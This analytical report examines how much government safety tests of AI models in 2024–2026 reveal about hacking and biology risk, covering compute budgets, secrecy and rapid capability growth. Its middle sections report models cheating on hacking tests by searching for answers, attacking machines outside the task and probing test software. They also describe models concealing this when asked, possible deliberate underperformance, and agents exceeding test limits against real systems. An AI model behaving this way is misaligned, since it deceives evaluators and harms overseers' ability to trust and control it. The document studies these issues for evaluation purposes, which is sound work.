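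Small computing budgets also affect results on the hardest tasks first, because the computing an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. A fixed limit may therefore be enough for easy tasks but stop the model partway through the long ones, which matter most for serious attacks.

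Letting a model use more tokens can greatly raise the estimate of what it can do. UK AISI measures a model's time horizon on hacking tasks, which is how long a task can take a human before the model's chance of completing it falls below 80%. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. For the best models in the study, the same increase in tokens raised the estimate from roughly two hours to 14 hours.

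*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) found similar effects in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the agent needed no special skill to get this improvement.

### How far this applies to the 2024 models

Sonnet did not necessarily have a gap of the same size. UK AISI notes that until recently a larger budget rarely changed the results, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Sonnet fits that description, since the second half of its message limit on Cybench added almost nothing and expert hints did not make its failed attacks succeed.

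GPT-4o, a reference model in both joint exercises, later took a much more demanding test, a simulated network attack with 32 steps. With a budget of 10 million tokens, it completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. GPT-4o was weaker than Sonnet at hacking, so this is only indirect evidence about Sonnet, but it does not suggest that the models of 2024 had great abilities that a bigger token budget would have revealed.

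There is much less reason to think the gap is small for o1, which had problems with tools and was still solving additional Cybench challenges near the message limit. In the joint tests, the hacking results for Sonnet are therefore a better basis for reassurance than those for o1.

Biology is harder to judge for both models. Simple software tools had raised Sonnet's score on sequence questions, and US AISI and UK AISI thought more specialised tools would probably raise its scores further. The later work on computing budgets did not include laboratory biology, where the levelling-off on medical questions may not apply.

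### When models recognise a test

If a model behaves differently because it is being tested, a better agent and a bigger budget don't correct for that. *The Evaluation Differential* gives rates at which models recognised that they were being tested, such as 26% on one software benchmark, but these rates don't establish how much that recognition changes a model's scores.

Suppose a model can solve half of a set of tasks, recognises 26% of them as tests, and fails every one it recognises. If recognition is unrelated to difficulty, its score falls from 50% to 37%. This would be a serious error, but the testers would still see that the model had the skill. To appear to lack the skill, the model would have to recognise nearly all the tasks it could solve.

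A model could plausibly recognise a hacking exercise as a test. UK AISI's standard prompt told the model that a flag was hidden at a certain address and asked whether it could find the flag, which any model that knows about hacking competitions could recognise as an exercise. Yet Sonnet solved 90% of the non-expert tasks in this format, so recognition alone did not stop it from trying. A model might even try harder in an obvious exercise, because it has less reason to refuse.

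The remaining worry is that a model might deliberately do worse than it can. UK AISI has found that models can sometimes do this when told to, but it had no evidence that they do it spontaneously. For Sonnet and o1, ordinary faults in the set-up are a better-supported reason to doubt the scores. That could change for later models, which are more capable and may recognise tests more reliably.

### Cheating on hacking tasks

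Models can also score higher than they should. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that five recent models tried to cheat on hacking tasks. The institute counted any action that broke the rules or went outside the limits of the task as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, and probed the testing software for the answer.

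All five models tried this at least some of the time. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 attempts per model:

| Model | Attempts with detected cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These rates count attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. UK AISI used another AI model to look for cheating in the records and thinks this search may have missed some cases. Its staff also read the records behind published scores, and as far as they know, no successful cheating has inflated any of them. Asking the models was a poor substitute for checking the records, because they did not reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

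Cheating is mainly a problem for tests that find a dangerous capability, because it can make a model look more skilled than it is. If a model gets the flag by finding the answer online, the testers may wrongly conclude that it can break into systems. Cheating casts less doubt on a test that finds no dangerous capability, since a model that fails even after cheating has shown no sign of hidden ability.

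Cheating can sometimes cause testers to underestimate a model. An agent may waste its budget looking for a shortcut to a problem it could have solved without cheating. The shortcut may also require a skill the task was not meant to measure. In one case, UK AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model wrote code, ran it on an outside service and used it to try to get into the institute's systems, which set off a security alert. An automatic grader would have recorded a failure, although the attempt revealed more about the model's hacking ability than many successes would have.

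There is no comparable count for the 2024 tests. The people who read the records of o1's attempts might have noticed obvious cheating. Any cheating they missed would mainly have made the models look better at hacking, so it gives little reason to think that Sonnet and o1 had more ability than they showed.

### Leaving a safety margin

People who find clean results useful can accept all of these gaps and still reasonably argue that testers can allow for them with a safety margin. Engineers don't need to know the exact load at which a bridge will collapse if they keep traffic well below it. Similarly, testers can measure how much a model's performance improves with better agents and larger budgets, and treat the model as dangerous before it reaches the level they are worried about. Goemans and colleagues' template for an inability argument included such a margin.

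To illustrate with UK AISI's figures, suppose a test with a small budget gives a model a time horizon of two hours, and earlier comparisons suggest that a large budget multiplies the horizon by seven. The testers should then treat the model as having a horizon of 14 hours. A clean result would provide some reassurance if the attack they fear would take an expert 100 hours, but none if it would take ten, even though the measured horizon was only two hours.

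The multiplier is hard to choose. A margin measured on older models may be too small for newer ones, which make better use of additional computing. The sevenfold figure also includes only the effect of the budget, not those of better agents, expert users and further training, which might add to it or overlap with it. And a multiplier doesn't help much if the model scores zero, so testers need to include tasks easy enough for the model to solve some of them if they are to tell how far it is from solving the harder ones.

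Testers can also reduce the margin they need by giving themselves advantages over ordinary users. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute now tests hacking with open internet access and with some of a model's safety filters disabled. This should bring its results closer to what a determined attacker could achieve, but it is also riskier. During one such test in July 2026, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Testers have to contain a capable model more carefully as they push it harder.

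For Sonnet, allowing a margin for ability the tests missed seems workable, at least in hacking. Sonnet had enough trouble with apprentice-level tasks that someone worried about expert-level attacks could assume it was considerably more capable than the tests showed and still conclude that it probably could not carry them out. For o1, the institutes did not measure enough for anyone to choose a margin with confidence.

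### What would settle the size of the gap

The most useful evidence would come from testing the same model again after people have had a year or so to learn how to use it. If the best agents built for o1 raised its Cybench score from 45% to 50%, the original test would have captured nearly all the model could do. If they raised it to 80%, the December result would have been a poor guide to what users could do. The tasks and the model version would have to stay the same, since otherwise the comparison would have the same problem as the one between the two apprentice-level scores. In the Sonnet report, US AISI and UK AISI said they planned more extensive tests after release.

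Testers can learn something sooner by watching whether the score is still rising when the computing budget runs out. If it is, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", large enough that more computing would not let the model solve harder tasks. A score that has levelled off is more reassuring, but McFadyen and colleagues caution that a time limit or a cap on the number of steps can also cause this, and that the score might rise again with a different agent.

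Several teams could therefore compete to get the highest score from one model on the same dangerous-capability tasks, each with its own agent and a generous budget. If their best results were close together and extra effort had stopped helping, it would be much less likely that the model could do far more than the tests showed. Readers would have good reason to distrust a single team's finding of no dangerous capability if one team far outscored the others. The three institutes' exercise with Llama was a small version of this, but it tested abilities that nobody was worried about.

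## What the governments did not publish

Better testing helps outsiders only if they see the results. US AISI and UK AISI withheld some of their results in 2024, and by late 2026 the US government was keeping even the rules of its testing program secret. Readers therefore have to decide how to account for unpublished results.

### What outsiders could not see in 2024

The largest gap was in biology, where UK AISI had findings on both models but released neither set. In its summary of each exercise, NIST wrote that the British institute "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time", and gave no reason. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted the omission on the day the Sonnet report appeared. Since the American questions covered ordinary research skills, the British findings may have been the only ones in either exercise that directly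 concerned weapons. Outsiders can't tell, because the o1 report doesn't describe the British biology tests either.

UK AISI also did not publish its 32 privately written hacking tasks, so outsiders could not try them or check how hard they were. It published one-line descriptions of six of the 47 tasks in the full set, including forging a security certificate and breaking out of a restricted part of a computer's file system.

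Government specialists read o1's attempts at the American hacking challenges and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and what the model's strengths might mean for real attacks. The o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI describes this review, but its American hacking results include only scores, not the specialists' opinions. UK AISI also gave no tasks or scores for the "additional testing" that showed o1-preview could help users avoid a defender's alarms.

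The governments also published each report after the model's release. The Sonnet report came out four weeks after the model, on November 19, 2024, and the o1 report thirteen days after, on December 18. Anthropic and OpenAI saw the findings before release, but their customers and critics of the releases did not.

On the day it released o1, OpenAI (2024) published a system card, a developer's description of a model and its safety tests. OpenAI wrote in it that the two institutes had tested a version of o1, but that these tests were "not included in this report". The results came out thirteen days later and were mostly unremarkable, apart from o1's successes in cryptography. The most likely explanation for the omission is therefore that the institutes had not finished writing up the results, rather than that the results were bad.

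### Why testers withhold results

UK AISI did explain that it used private hacking tasks to keep the answers out of models' training data and to imitate specific, plausible kinds of misuse. A model that has seen a task's solution can repeat it without having the skill, so leaked tasks would make later models look more dangerous than they are.

These omissions prevent readers from checking the work. US AISI did publish how often each model solved each of the 40 public Cybench challenges, so readers can see that o1's extra successes were all in cryptography. Nobody outside UK AISI can make the same comparison for its tasks, or work out from the published figures whether o1's apprentice-level score was 36% or 46%.

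The obvious reason for secrecy in biology is safety. A good test of whether a model can help make a weapon has to contain questions that a weapon-maker would want answered, along with the correct answers. An attacker could even use a score alone to choose a model. But anyone could buy access to Sonnet and try it, so publishing a score would have added much less danger than publishing the questions. UK AISI withheld both, so readers could not see its evidence on one of the harms they had most reason to worry about.

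Two other possible reasons concern the companies. Testers see a model before the developer's competitors do, and may have to leave out details that the developer considers confidential, so readers may not know exactly what was tested or with which protections. Testers also depend on developers for access to models, and could lose it by embarrassing them. That gives testers a motive to soften their reports, and readers can't easily tell whether they have. Nothing in the 2024 reports shows that either reason affected what they included, and the institutes did publish the failure of Sonnet's safeguards, which reflected badly on Anthropic.

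Only some of these reasons for withholding a result depend on what the result was. The risk of leaking test questions is the same whether a model does well or badly. Safety may be a reason to withhold a finding that a model is useful for making pathogens, but not a finding that it is useless. Companies, too, mainly object to publishing bad news. What an unpublished result implies therefore depends on whether the testers would have published a reassuring one.

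### When a missing result is a warning

In 1981 two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, separately worked out what buyers should conclude when a seller could prove how good a product is but doesn't. Their argument carries over easily to AI. In a simple example, ten companies each have one model, and the models' danger scores run from 1 (harmless) to 10. Each company knows its own score and can publish it or keep quiet, but can't lie about it.

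If all ten keep quiet, buyers assume that each model has the average score, 5.5. The five companies with scores of 1 to 5 then do better by publishing. Buyers can work out that the remaining five average 8, so the companies with a 6 and a 7 publish as well. The last three average 9, so the company with an 8 publishes. That raises the average to 9.5, so the company with a 9 publishes too. Only the company with a 10 stays quiet, and buyers correctly assume that it has the worst score.

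The argument holds only if publishing has no downside, buyers know each company has a score, and every company wants to look safe. It doesn't fit UK AISI well, because the institute had nothing to sell and no obvious wish to make Sonnet look harmless, and publishing biology results could be dangerous. It fits developers better, since a company that has seen favorable government results would normally want to advertise them. But it can mislead about developers too, as it would have with o1's system card.

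At the other extreme, an institute might have a rule against publishing any biology findings. A missing result is then equally likely whether the model is dangerous or harmless, so it should not change the reader's estimate.

A reader usually doesn't know which policy the testers follow when publishing results. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that UK AISI found something alarming in one model, and that the institute withholds either all biology findings or only alarming ones. If the institute publishes no result, the estimate should change as follows.

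| Reader's probability that the institute withholds everything by rule | Estimate that the finding was alarming |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 0% | 100% |

A second missing result can be reassuring. For the reader who gave each policy a 50% chance, the estimate rose to 18% after the institute withheld its findings on Sonnet. If the institute then withholds its findings on o1 as well, there are two possible explanations. Under the selective policy, it would withhold both only if both models were alarming, which had a 1% chance if the two findings are independent, whereas under the rule it would withhold both every time. The reader should now be 99% sure that there is a rule, and the estimate for each model falls back to about 11%.

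Sonnet and o1 were fairly similar models, though, so the two findings were probably not independent. If an alarming finding on one guaranteed an alarming finding on the other, the estimate would stay at 18%. UK AISI may also have adopted a rule only after seeing something alarming, in which case the rule itself would be a warning sign.

Still, a rule better explains what happened in 2024. The institute withheld results in the same field for two models from rival companies, and NIST used identical wording both times. UK AISI published unwelcome results in other fields. The missing biology results therefore justify raising the risk estimate only slightly, if at all. They also can't be counted as clean results, which is an easy mistake when a report contains no bad news about biology.

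### What UK AISI and the companies have published since

UK AISI later published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing and includes the result on virus-recovery protocols. Trends across models help readers guess what the institute might have seen in 2024, but they can't replace its unpublished findings on Sonnet and o1.

The institute has also published bad news about a single model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that UK AISI disclosed the July incident in its hacking test on August 4, 2026, and reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the test's limits in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic released its own investigation in October, alongside an independent one by the institute. This makes it harder to believe that UK AISI hides everything embarrassing, although an incident that affects outsiders is much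 harder to hide than a test score.

Developers' system cards have varied in how much they disclose about government tests. Anthropic's February 2025 card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet named both institutes and the broad areas they had tested but gave no scores. OpenAI's July 2025 card for ChatGPT agent was more specific, reporting that UK AISI had found jailbreaks that worked across many harmful requests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on the scope of redactions, so readers know that the company has removed some material.

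### The secret American framework

The American government has been testing more models while publishing less about the tests. In May 2026 it had new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The next month, officials told CAISI, as US AISI was then called, to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported this from a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. CAISI was to keep testing and sharing its results within the government.

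The order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would let the government examine models before release. When officials finished the framework around the start of August, they decided to show it only to participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out that this left researchers, policymakers and American allies guessing how it worked.

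The Next Web reported that officials had classified both the hacking benchmarks and the threshold that determines which models the framework covers. They had not classified the framework itself but still refused to release it. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, said there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works."

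The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains the group's complaint that the government had not disclosed the framework's contents, its legal basis, or which companies were taking part. The suit produced 132 pages within two weeks, but the critic Gary Marcus, who saw them, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

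The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, but the government refused that too on October 30. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal in early November. The government had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31, among those records. One of the exemptions the government cited for it protects classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the August statement that the framework wasn't classified.

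This secrecy covers every model, so it isn't a warning about any particular one, but it makes clean results from the program nearly useless to outsiders. If the government announced that a new model had passed, readers would not know which abilities the testers had looked for, how hard they had tried or what score would have worried them. Without that information, readers have no good way to estimate the test's detection power and could not rule out either 20% or 90%.

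### The request to keep models from British testers

In September 2026 the American government also limited who else could test new models. Claude Mythos 5.1, released early that month, was the first Anthropic model that UK AISI did not get to test before release, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that UK AISI would not get access to these either.

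Politico reported the reason on September 24. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that it had the right to go first "because they're American companies".

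That is a reason to delay publication, not to ban it permanently. British results published a month after a model's release would be nearly as useful as earlier results for estimating the danger from AI over the next decade, but no use for deciding whether the release should go ahead. The request also prevented an institute that still published its findings from getting early access, while the American testers had reportedly paused their public reports.

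On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the US government had dropped the request, so American developers could again give UK AISI early access. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, repeated this but had no immediate response from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic. If the Telegraph was right, the companies again decide whether UK AISI tests their models before release, as they did in 2024. The lack of a UK AISI report on a new model could now mean that the institute found something alarming, found nothing worth publishing, or never had the model.

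### Reporting standards and outside review

Some of these problems are fairly easy to fix. STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers published in August 2025, lists what a developer should disclose about its tests for chemical and biological dangers. The items include what the test is meant to measure, an example question, how the testers graded the answers, which version of the model they used, how they tried to draw out its abilities, how well people do on the same test, and what result would cause concern.

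A tester can disclose all of this while keeping nearly every question private, so neither safety nor the risk of leaks justifies publishing nothing. The 2024 joint reports cover the model version, the set-up and the margins of error well, but they don't specify what result would be cause for concern, because the institutes never decided on one. The British biology tests were not published, so they would fail on every item.

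STREAM is voluntary and meant for companies rather than governments. The American government moved away from disclosure when it classified its threshold. There has been more progress on disclosing omissions. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, lets companies redact the safety documents it requires them to publish. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reasons for redacting it allow, and keep the full text for five years. The law applies to developers, so it would not have required UK AISI to explain its missing biology results.

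A few independent scientists with security clearance could read the results that really are too dangerous to publish and describe them in general terms. They might confirm that the tests covered weapons-related skills, or that the institute withheld the findings under a rule that applied to every model. The second statement alone would bring the reader whose estimate rose to 18% back to 10%. The published o1 results included no such confirmation. NIST credited outside specialists with helping US AISI, but they all came from other US government agencies.

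Such reviewers would have to report on every model. If they could report only good news, readers would have to guess about the reviewers' silence instead of the institute's. Testers can avoid much of this guessing without reviewers by announcing beforehand what they will publish, whatever they find. If UK AISI had said before testing Sonnet that it would release no biology findings on any model, readers would have had no reason to infer anything from the missing findings.

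## How long a clean result stays true

A test result describes a model at the time of testing, and it can become a worse guide to danger in two ways. People may learn to get more out of the tested model, so that the finding is no longer true. Companies may also release stronger models, so that the finding, though still true, covers less and less of what an attacker can use. Since the joint tests of Sonnet and o1, new models have mattered far more than new tools for old models.

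### Better tools for the same model

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI measured how much a model's performance on SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering problems, improves with better agent software. It compared the strongest model in a basic agent with the best agent outside developers had built by the same date. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the outside agents raised the average success rate by almost 40%.

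The institutes ran the joint tests at that time, using simple agents. UK AISI also found that a new model in a basic agent had historically not matched the best agent built on the previous generation. This weakens the finding that o1 was about as capable as models already on sale, because some customers were running those older models in better software than the institutes used.

These figures are for writing software, and the benefit for hacking may have been smaller. GPT-4o's poor result on the simulated network attack also suggested that tools can help a weak model only to a limited extent.

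### Hacking tests from 2024 to 2026

Newer models changed the results much more. UK AISI has tested hacking since 2023, but it has replaced its tests as they became too easy for newer models, so the table shows a series of related tests rather than one continuous scale.

| Date | UK AISI test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Apprentice-level tasks | Just over 10% success on average |
| Late 2024 | Apprentice-level tasks, best of ten attempts | Sonnet 36%, o1 36% or 46% |
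| 2025 | Apprentice-level tasks | 50% success on average |
| 2025 | Expert-level tasks | First success by any model |
| April 2026 | Hardest set of short tasks | GPT-5.5 71.4%, Claude Mythos Preview 68.6% |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones, a weakly defended network | Mythos Preview finishes 3 of 10 runs |
| November 2026 | Zero Energy, a better defended network | GPT-6.2 Astra finishes 12 of 12 runs |

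The late-2024 scores are Pass@10 and would be lower as averages.

Digital Today reported the April scores on short tasks. GPT-5.5 also took under 11 minutes to solve a reverse-engineering problem that UK AISI thought might take a human expert about 12 hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes the institute's view that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

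The Last Ones is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model must attack from start to finish. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. No public model had completed it before April 2026. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The same version was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

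UK AISI had deliberately left a route through The Last Ones for models to find, but it left none in Zero Energy, a range with stronger security controls (UK AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). It spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the range. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

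The attacks were also cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on the institute's technical report, gives GPT-6.2 Astra a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

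KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) sets out the limits of this result. UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. No security team was watching the network, so the test could not show whether the models would have escaped detection. The test network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than UK AISI had intended. Even so, the test shows that two models could find a way into a network where nobody had deliberately left one. In 2024, Sonnet failed to finish apprentice-level attacks even with expert help.

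Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies, the agency warned that risk analyses from 2025 or earlier are now likely out of date. It thought the latest models could possibly, perhaps likely, compromise some British company networks, but did not take the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

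### How quickly a finding about one model can age

Conclusions about GPT-6 Astra changed within months. By September 2026, the security company Irregular had tested the model and found that it could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities, but Irregular wrote in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In December, UK AISI reported that the model had broken into Zero Energy in every completed run.

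Both findings can be true, since Zero Energy had no active defenders and may have been easier than Irregular's hardest targets. But anyone who had concluded from Irregular's finding that the model could not break into a carefully secured network would have had to drop that conclusion by the end of the year.

The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra also shows how suddenly a clean result can stop being true. All three models in the Zero Energy test came out between July and November 2026, and the success rate went from zero to 100%. Attacks with many steps tend to produce such jumps. If an attack has 32 independent steps and allows no retries, a model that completes each step 90% of the time finishes the attack only 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it finishes 52% of the time. Testers who report only whether a model finished can therefore miss how close it came.

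### The pace of growth

METR's time horizons give a smoother measure, mostly for software tasks. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, a lower threshold than the 80% UK AISI uses. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours.

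The two lengths come from different sets of tasks. METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*, so they could not measure much longer horizons. METR has since added far longer and more open-ended tasks. The figures are also not exactly consistent, because doubling every 3.6 months for 20 months would have turned one hour into 47 hours. The rate is good enough for planning, but not for predicting what a model will do on a particular date.

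The 27-hour figure also applies only to tasks with answers that software can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Hacking is closer to the tasks that software can check.

UK AISI has also found that models' hacking abilities are growing faster. In early 2023, the longest hacking tasks that models could complete took a person under ten minutes. By mid-2025, models could complete tasks that take a person more than an hour, and UK AISI estimated that this length was doubling roughly every eight months. By April 2026, the institute had found that it was doubling every four months, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*.

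The joint report on Sonnet came out 28 days after the model. At these rates, the best available model would be able to complete longer tasks as time passed, and the table shows how many times longer after various delays.

| Time since the test | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 1.08 times | 1.19 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 3.2 times |
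| 1 year | 2.8 times | 10 times |
| 2 years | 8 times | 102 times |

A month's delay before publication therefore makes little difference, even at the faster rate. Relying on the report a year later is a bigger problem, because by then the best models can handle tasks ten times as long. In 2024 the slower rate was probably more accurate, and at that rate the report's findings would have stayed true for more than twice as long.

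The rate could change again. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from earlier in 2026, also reported tenfold yearly growth, up from about threefold before 2024, but predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR has since studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Its central estimate, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate well. If it is right, retesting dates based on older growth rates will be too late.

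### When downloadable models catch up

Some reassuring results depend on a company controlling who can use its model and what for. A company that keeps its model closed can monitor customers, block requests, ban accounts and withdraw the model. It loses these options if it makes the model open-weight, which lets anyone download and run the trained parameters.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI compared two open-weight models with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the longer cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

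Safeguards hardly slowed the testers down. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model, sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past refusals by asking a few more times. Price was no obstacle either. A long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro was less capable on the range.

Suppose a company shows that its new model can hack like an expert but that its safeguards reliably stop customers from using this ability. The result may stay true of the company's model for years. But it would offer reassurance about hacking in general for only four to seven months if open models keep trailing closed ones by that long, because attackers could then download a similar model without the safeguards. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November 2026, that period would end between March and June 2027.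 The NCSC likewise expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027. UK AISI cautions that it can't tell from its measurements whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in spring 2026.

An open-weight model needs a stronger clean result before release than a closed model does. If a closed model turns out to be more capable than the tests showed, its developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so its developer has to allow for every improvement users might make for as long as copies exist.

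### A model of testing and delay

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a simple mathematical model of how tests can fall behind. They rank all dangerous capabilities on one scale and treat the highest level that any test detects as the testers' estimate. Tests in this model never give false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

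The result depends on how thoroughly the testers cover each level, which Bova and colleagues call test sensitivity, *r*. Suppose the best AI has passed a danger threshold *y*\* and now stands at a higher level *y*. If sensitivity is the same at every level between them, then:

P(tests have missed the crossing) = exp[−*r*(*y* − *y*\*)]

The tests have a 14% chance of missing an AI that is one step past the threshold if their sensitivity is 2, and a 61% chance if it is 0.5. The chance of a miss shrinks as the AI goes further past the threshold, because more of the tests can detect it.

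Bova and colleagues assume that AI advances one step per period on a scale from 0 to 10. They compare thorough testing with testing that is a quarter as sensitive. The lags below are averages over only the cases in which testers detect the crossing.

| Where testing becomes very sparse | Lag, thorough | Lag, weaker | Missed, thorough | Missed, weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps | Almost never | Just under 10% |
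| One step above the threshold | Just under 0.5 | 1.27 | About 10% | 40% |
| Below the threshold | About 1 | About 1 | Over 80% | Over 80% |

Testing is weaker in the second row than in the first, and the lag is shorter only because the testers never detect many of the crossings that stronger testing would have found late. In the last row, extra effort on easy tests hardly helps because the danger lies beyond the range that the testers cover well.

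If the threshold is expert-level hacking, the joint tests most resembled the last row, because only two of UK AISI's tasks were at that level. Testing only for extreme dangers would not solve the problem, because when Bova and colleagues put nearly all the effort well above the threshold, detection came about a step later and testers knew little beforehand about how dangerous AI was becoming. They recommend dividing the effort between tests near the current frontier and harder ones.

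The steps have no fixed length in months. If one step is one doubling of METR's time horizon, a lag of 1.5 steps is a little over five months at the latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, and a year at one doubling every eight months. But the lag shortens only if testers speed up as AI progress does. UK AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, and in that time a horizon doubling every 3.6 months would have grown to 2.6 times its original length.

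The numbers Bova and colleagues chose are illustrative. A single scale is also a simplification, as o1's uneven hacking results showed. Bova and colleagues point out that detecting a danger isn't enough if people under a tight deadline dismiss the first warning as a false alarm.

### Whether the 2024 results misled anyone

Someone who thought in 2024 that clean results meant little can now cite Zero Energy as evidence. Within two years of the o1 report, models went from solving fewer than half of the apprentice-level tasks to breaking into a network that security specialists had hardened. Anyone who took the reports as reassurance about AI in 2026 would have been badly wrong.

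Extrapolating from past trends would also have underestimated how quickly models improved at hacking. If models could manage hacking tasks of about an hour in mid-2025, a doubling every eight months implies about two and a half hours by April 2026. That month, Mythos Preview completed an attack that takes an expert about 20 hours in three of ten runs. That is below the 50% success rate that a time horizon requires, and larger computing budgets explain part of the gap, but the old trend was still much too slow.

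The reply is that the institutes tested two models and, in hacking, described them accurately. UK AISI first saw a model complete an expert-level task in 2025, which fits the modest results of late 2024. Later tests detected improvements in the models, and UK AISI reported the large jumps of April 2026 within weeks. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out its coming Astra model having reached "Critical", the company's highest level of hacking danger. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. UK AISI's results on Zero Energy then supported the Critical rating for both Astra models.

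On hacking, this reply is convincing. The 2024 results were right about Sonnet and probably about o1, and they gave later testers a baseline. They were not good evidence about models two years later, and the institutes had not claimed they were.

The reply is weaker for biology. UK AISI found that models first beat PhD-level experts on its open-ended biology questions at the start of 2024 and first wrote workable laboratory protocols late that year. The published American tests, in which Sonnet mostly scored below experts, therefore already gave an incomplete picture when they appeared.

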